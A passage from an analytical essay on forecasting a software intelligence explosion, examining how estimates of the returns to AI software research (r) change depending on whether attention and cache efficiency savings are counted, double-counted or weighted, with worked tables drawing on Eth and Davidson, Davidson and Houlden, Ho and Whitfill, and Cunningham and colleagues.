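Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of language models' efficiency at six months, for both training and running them, as a compromise between two estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of about eight months covers only training, and Eth and Davidson think it is too slow because it leaves out improvements made after pre-training. An informal analysis of token prices gave 3.6 months for running costs, which they think is too fast because it includes better chips and lower profit margins. The choice matters a lot because, if research input grows at a log rate of 1.0, r is 1.0 with a doubling time of eight months, 1.4 with six months and 2.3 with 3.6 months.

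Their evidence on r comes mostly from estimates for other kinds of software, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents. The estimate they consider most relevant is for image recognition, with a median of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They are cautious about using it to predict an explosion because it measures training compute. Epoch AI also estimated r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure how efficiently the programs run, but the programs have little in common with a language model and its cache.

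Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines a doubling of software as being able to run twice as many copies of an AI system on the same compute. Improvements that make each copy smarter or faster count as a doubling if they speed up research as much as doubling the copies would. By this definition, more efficient attention counts in full. But Davidson and Houlden also start their calculation from the image recognition figure, then adjust it step by step.

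| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the benefit of more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolding and other gains after pre-training | 4 |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

They use 1.2 as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Most of the steps behind this estimate are judgments. The first adjustment, for example, assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice, while toy machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

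An appendix considers only efficiency, leaving out the benefit of smarter models. Davidson and Houlden again start from 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency might only double running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other techniques, including distillation, quantization and "more efficient caching of results and activations". They don't say how much each contributes. Davidson had earlier estimated the returns for an efficiency-only loop at about 1, 1.5 and 1.6, using different methods, and thought such a loop was about as likely as not to accelerate for a time.

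### Doubts about the data

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind these estimates are poor. They estimated r for language models by counting research papers, and got a central value above 1 with wide uncertainty. But counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For instance, transformers use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. These connections add a layer's output to its input.

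They also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's compute spending, which grew at a log rate of 1.3, and its staff, which grew at 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and assumed that software efficiency grew at 1.1:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill expect that counting the researchers there would reduce the growth of research input and raise r. The 1.1 figure is a single average rate for training efficiency, so it leaves out most savings from more efficient attention, and including them would also raise r. But holding compute fixed cuts r by a factor of three in a simple model where labour makes up a third of research input, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

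Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is today. In their model, progress accelerates without further growth in compute or staff if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to training efficiency) > 1

Here "response" means the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. They calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. The product is therefore about 0.6, and r would have to be about two-thirds higher for it to reach 1.

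A forecaster can't close that gap by adding attention savings to r. The model defines software efficiency by training compute, so adding the savings would count them as if they made AI systems more capable. The savings belong with inference compute, which is a separate research input in the model. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research or how fast that spending grows.

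### Three bookkeeping rules

A forecaster could exclude attention savings when estimating r, add them in full, or weight them by their effect on research output. Suppose training efficiency grows threefold a year, attention savings reduce the chip time per AI researcher by a further factor of 1.5 a year, and research input grows at a log rate of 1.0. In natural logarithms, the first two rates are 1.10 and 0.41.

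| Rule | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the savings | 1.10 ÷ 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Add them in full | (1.10 + 0.41) ÷ 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Give them half weight | (1.10 + 0.5 × 0.41) ÷ 1.0 | 1.3 |

Davidson and Houlden's model shows what these differences would mean for takeoff. In the model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent *p* reflects the diminishing returns to parallel work and the need for experiments as well as labour. Their median for p is 0.3, while the simpler formula in the first section amounts to setting p at 1. The model also lowers r by an equal amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. In their central case, that limit is about 44 doublings away.

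| r at the start | Length of the second doubling relative to the first | Doublings before progress starts to slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | 4 |
| 1.3 | 95% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 15 |

The choice of rule hardly affects the pace at first, but it greatly affects how long progress keeps accelerating. Fifteen doublings improve software about 30,000-fold, and four improve it 16-fold.

Excluding the savings makes sense for a loop that works only by making AI systems more capable. Adding them in full makes sense if doubling training efficiency helps research exactly as much as halving the chip time per researcher. Otherwise, the savings need a weight.

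In Ho and Whitfill's model, one doubling of training efficiency is worth *c* doublings of the number of researchers. An attention saving that doubles the number of researchers is therefore worth 1/*c* doublings of training efficiency, so its weight is 1/*c*. The half weight in the illustration assumes a *c* of 2, the value that Davidson and Houlden chose for the benefit of better training. If all training gains instead came from smaller models of the same quality, *c* would be 0.5 and attention savings would get double weight.

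The threshold for an r measured on training is 1/c. Converting everything into numbers of researchers is simpler, because the threshold is then always 1. The attention savings in the illustration then always add 0.4.

| Value of c | r from training gains alone | r with attention savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Attention savings matter most when training gains do little for research. With a c of 0.5, they raise r from well below the threshold for accelerating progress to just under it. With a c of 2, progress accelerates with or without them. Eth and Davidson consider new capabilities much more important than pure efficiency, which suggests a high c, but there is little evidence.

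All these figures assume that researchers have enough compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute would divide every number in the table by three, leaving all of them below 1. That correction could be too large or too small, because Whitfill and Wu could not establish how easily labour can replace compute.

The weight should not discount again for researchers getting in each other's way, because r already includes that discount. The saving should be measured as the reduction in chip time over all of an AI researcher's work.

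### Counting the same gain twice

The estimated gain in training efficiency may already include part of any fall in the compute needed to run a model. If a smaller model reaches the same quality with *E* times less training compute, the Chinchilla rule implies that it also takes about √*E* times less compute to run, even if attention is unchanged.

In the illustration, *E* is 3 and its square root is about 1.7. Suppose a forecaster compares this year's models with last year's of equal quality and finds that chip time per token has fallen by a factor of 2.6. The smaller model accounts for a factor of 1.7, and better attention accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. Adding the whole fall to the training gain would give an r of (1.10 + 0.96) ÷ 1.0 = 2.1, when it should be 1.5.

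Davidson and Houlden point out that the square root is only a rule of thumb, because many improvements speed up training and running by similar amounts. A threefold training gain could therefore reduce running costs by anything from 1.7-fold to threefold. At the upper end, the training gain would explain the whole 2.6-fold fall, with none of it due to attention.

Cache comparisons have the same problem. A smaller model usually has fewer or narrower layers, so its cache would shrink even with the same type of attention. The safest comparison is between models of the same size and quality that differ only in attention, as in Shazeer's experiments with multi-query attention.

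Davidson and Houlden also use a square root in their main estimate, but it doesn't count anything twice there. When a developer doubles training compute by buying more chips, the resulting model is better but takes about 1.4 times as much compute to run. The same improvement from software doesn't require a larger model, so they add half a doubling to the value of a training gain.

Their efficiency-only range of 1 to 2 is easier to misuse because it already includes an allowance for better caching. A forecaster who takes a value near the top and then adds cache savings would count some of those savings twice.

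### Leaving out the engineers

An estimate of r also needs to count the work that produced the gains it includes. If it counts attention savings as research output, it should count the work of attention researchers and kernel engineers as research input.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate research input growth by averaging the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending. Suppose attention work takes a fifth of spending, and everything else grows at a log rate of 1.0. With attention savings counted in full, r depends on how fast attention work grows.

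| Growth rate of attention work | Growth rate of all research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Leaving these engineers out doesn't change the estimate of r if their number grows at the same rate as the rest of the research workforce, because r depends on the workforce's growth rate, not its size. But if companies have been expanding their inference teams faster than their other research teams, leaving these engineers out makes the estimate too high.

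Dividing the whole field's efficiency gains by the growth of OpenAI's workforce also creates a mismatch, because people outside OpenAI found some of those gains, including latent attention. A forecaster could count only the gains that OpenAI's own staff found, or include outside researchers in the input. The first is hard because companies don't publish all their methods, and the second is hard because many attention papers have had no effect on large models.

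Once AI systems do some of the research, attention savings also increase research input. Suppose inference takes a fifth of research spending and the other growth rates are as before. A 1.5-fold annual saving then adds 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08 to the growth of research input, and r falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring research input by total spending, adjusted for changes in prices. This would capture the saving if the price index used the cost per token, but not if it used the cost per chip-hour.

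### One-off and continuing gains

A gain that happens only once makes the loop run faster, but doesn't affect whether it accelerates. In the growth equation from the first section, suppose a one-off saving multiplies the number of AI researchers by *k* at every level of other software efficiency *A*. The proportional growth rate of A changes from A^(λ−β) to

k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The factor k^λ is the same at every level of A, so the threshold for r is still 1.

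In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If a one-off saving doubles the number of researchers at the start, and this doubles the pace of research, the same doublings take about 15, 20, 28, 37 and 50 days. Software then doubles about seven and a half times in the first year instead of five and a half, but each doubling still takes 35% longer than the last.

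*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements compound across development cycles only if this number is above 1, but progress can also be rapid when it is lower. A one-off saving adds to progress without changing the reproduction number, just as infected travellers arriving in a city add cases without changing how many people each case infects.

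One-off gains can also distort estimates of r from past data. Attention savings of 1.5-fold a year compound to 7.6-fold over five years. A forecaster who measured r over those years and counted the savings in full would estimate r at 1.5. If no more savings of this kind were available, r for later research would be 1.1.

The contribution can also shrink while researchers are still finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. Suppose attention takes half of the chip time and everything else takes the other half. Doubling the efficiency of attention reduces total chip time to 75% of the original, which makes the whole system 1.33 times as efficient. The next doubling makes the system only 1.2 times as efficient as it was before that doubling, and the one after that 1.11 times.

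They call the result a growth spurt and expect AI systems to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as optimising inference. Some of the first gains from automated research might therefore come from such work. A forecaster who estimated r during such a spurt would probably get too high a number.

The best reply is that all software progress consists of one-off gains. Researchers could invent the transformer only once, and a developer can switch to the Chinchilla rule only once. In their paper's appendix, Eth and Davidson describe progress as a stream of ideas that each improve software by some proportion. If the ideas keep coming at a constant rate, software improves exponentially, and r measures how much more effort it takes to keep them coming. Excluding latent attention because it is a one-off would then mean excluding all other software progress too. Once caches are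 small enough, engineers can work on whatever then takes the most chip time.

Eth and Davidson also suggest why the stream might continue. If a field has many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative effort tends to solve a similar number of them. Transistor and solar panel costs have fallen in roughly this way for decades, although many different inventions contributed.

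This is a good argument for including attention savings in an estimate of r for all software, where new techniques can replace exhausted ones. It doesn't justify assuming that attention itself will keep contributing a 1.5-fold gain each year, and the series of cache reductions is too ambiguous to show whether it will.

There may also be less room for this kind of progress than for improvements in capability. Davidson and Houlden think the limits on reducing the compute needed for a fixed level of capability could be much closer than the limits on raising capability with fixed compute. They are discussing training, but running a model of fixed capability must also take some minimum amount of compute.

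If attention savings count as software progress, they also count as progress towards those limits. To derive their median, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by 0.17 for every tenfold improvement in software. On that assumption, five years of 1.5-fold annual savings would lower r for later research by about 0.15.
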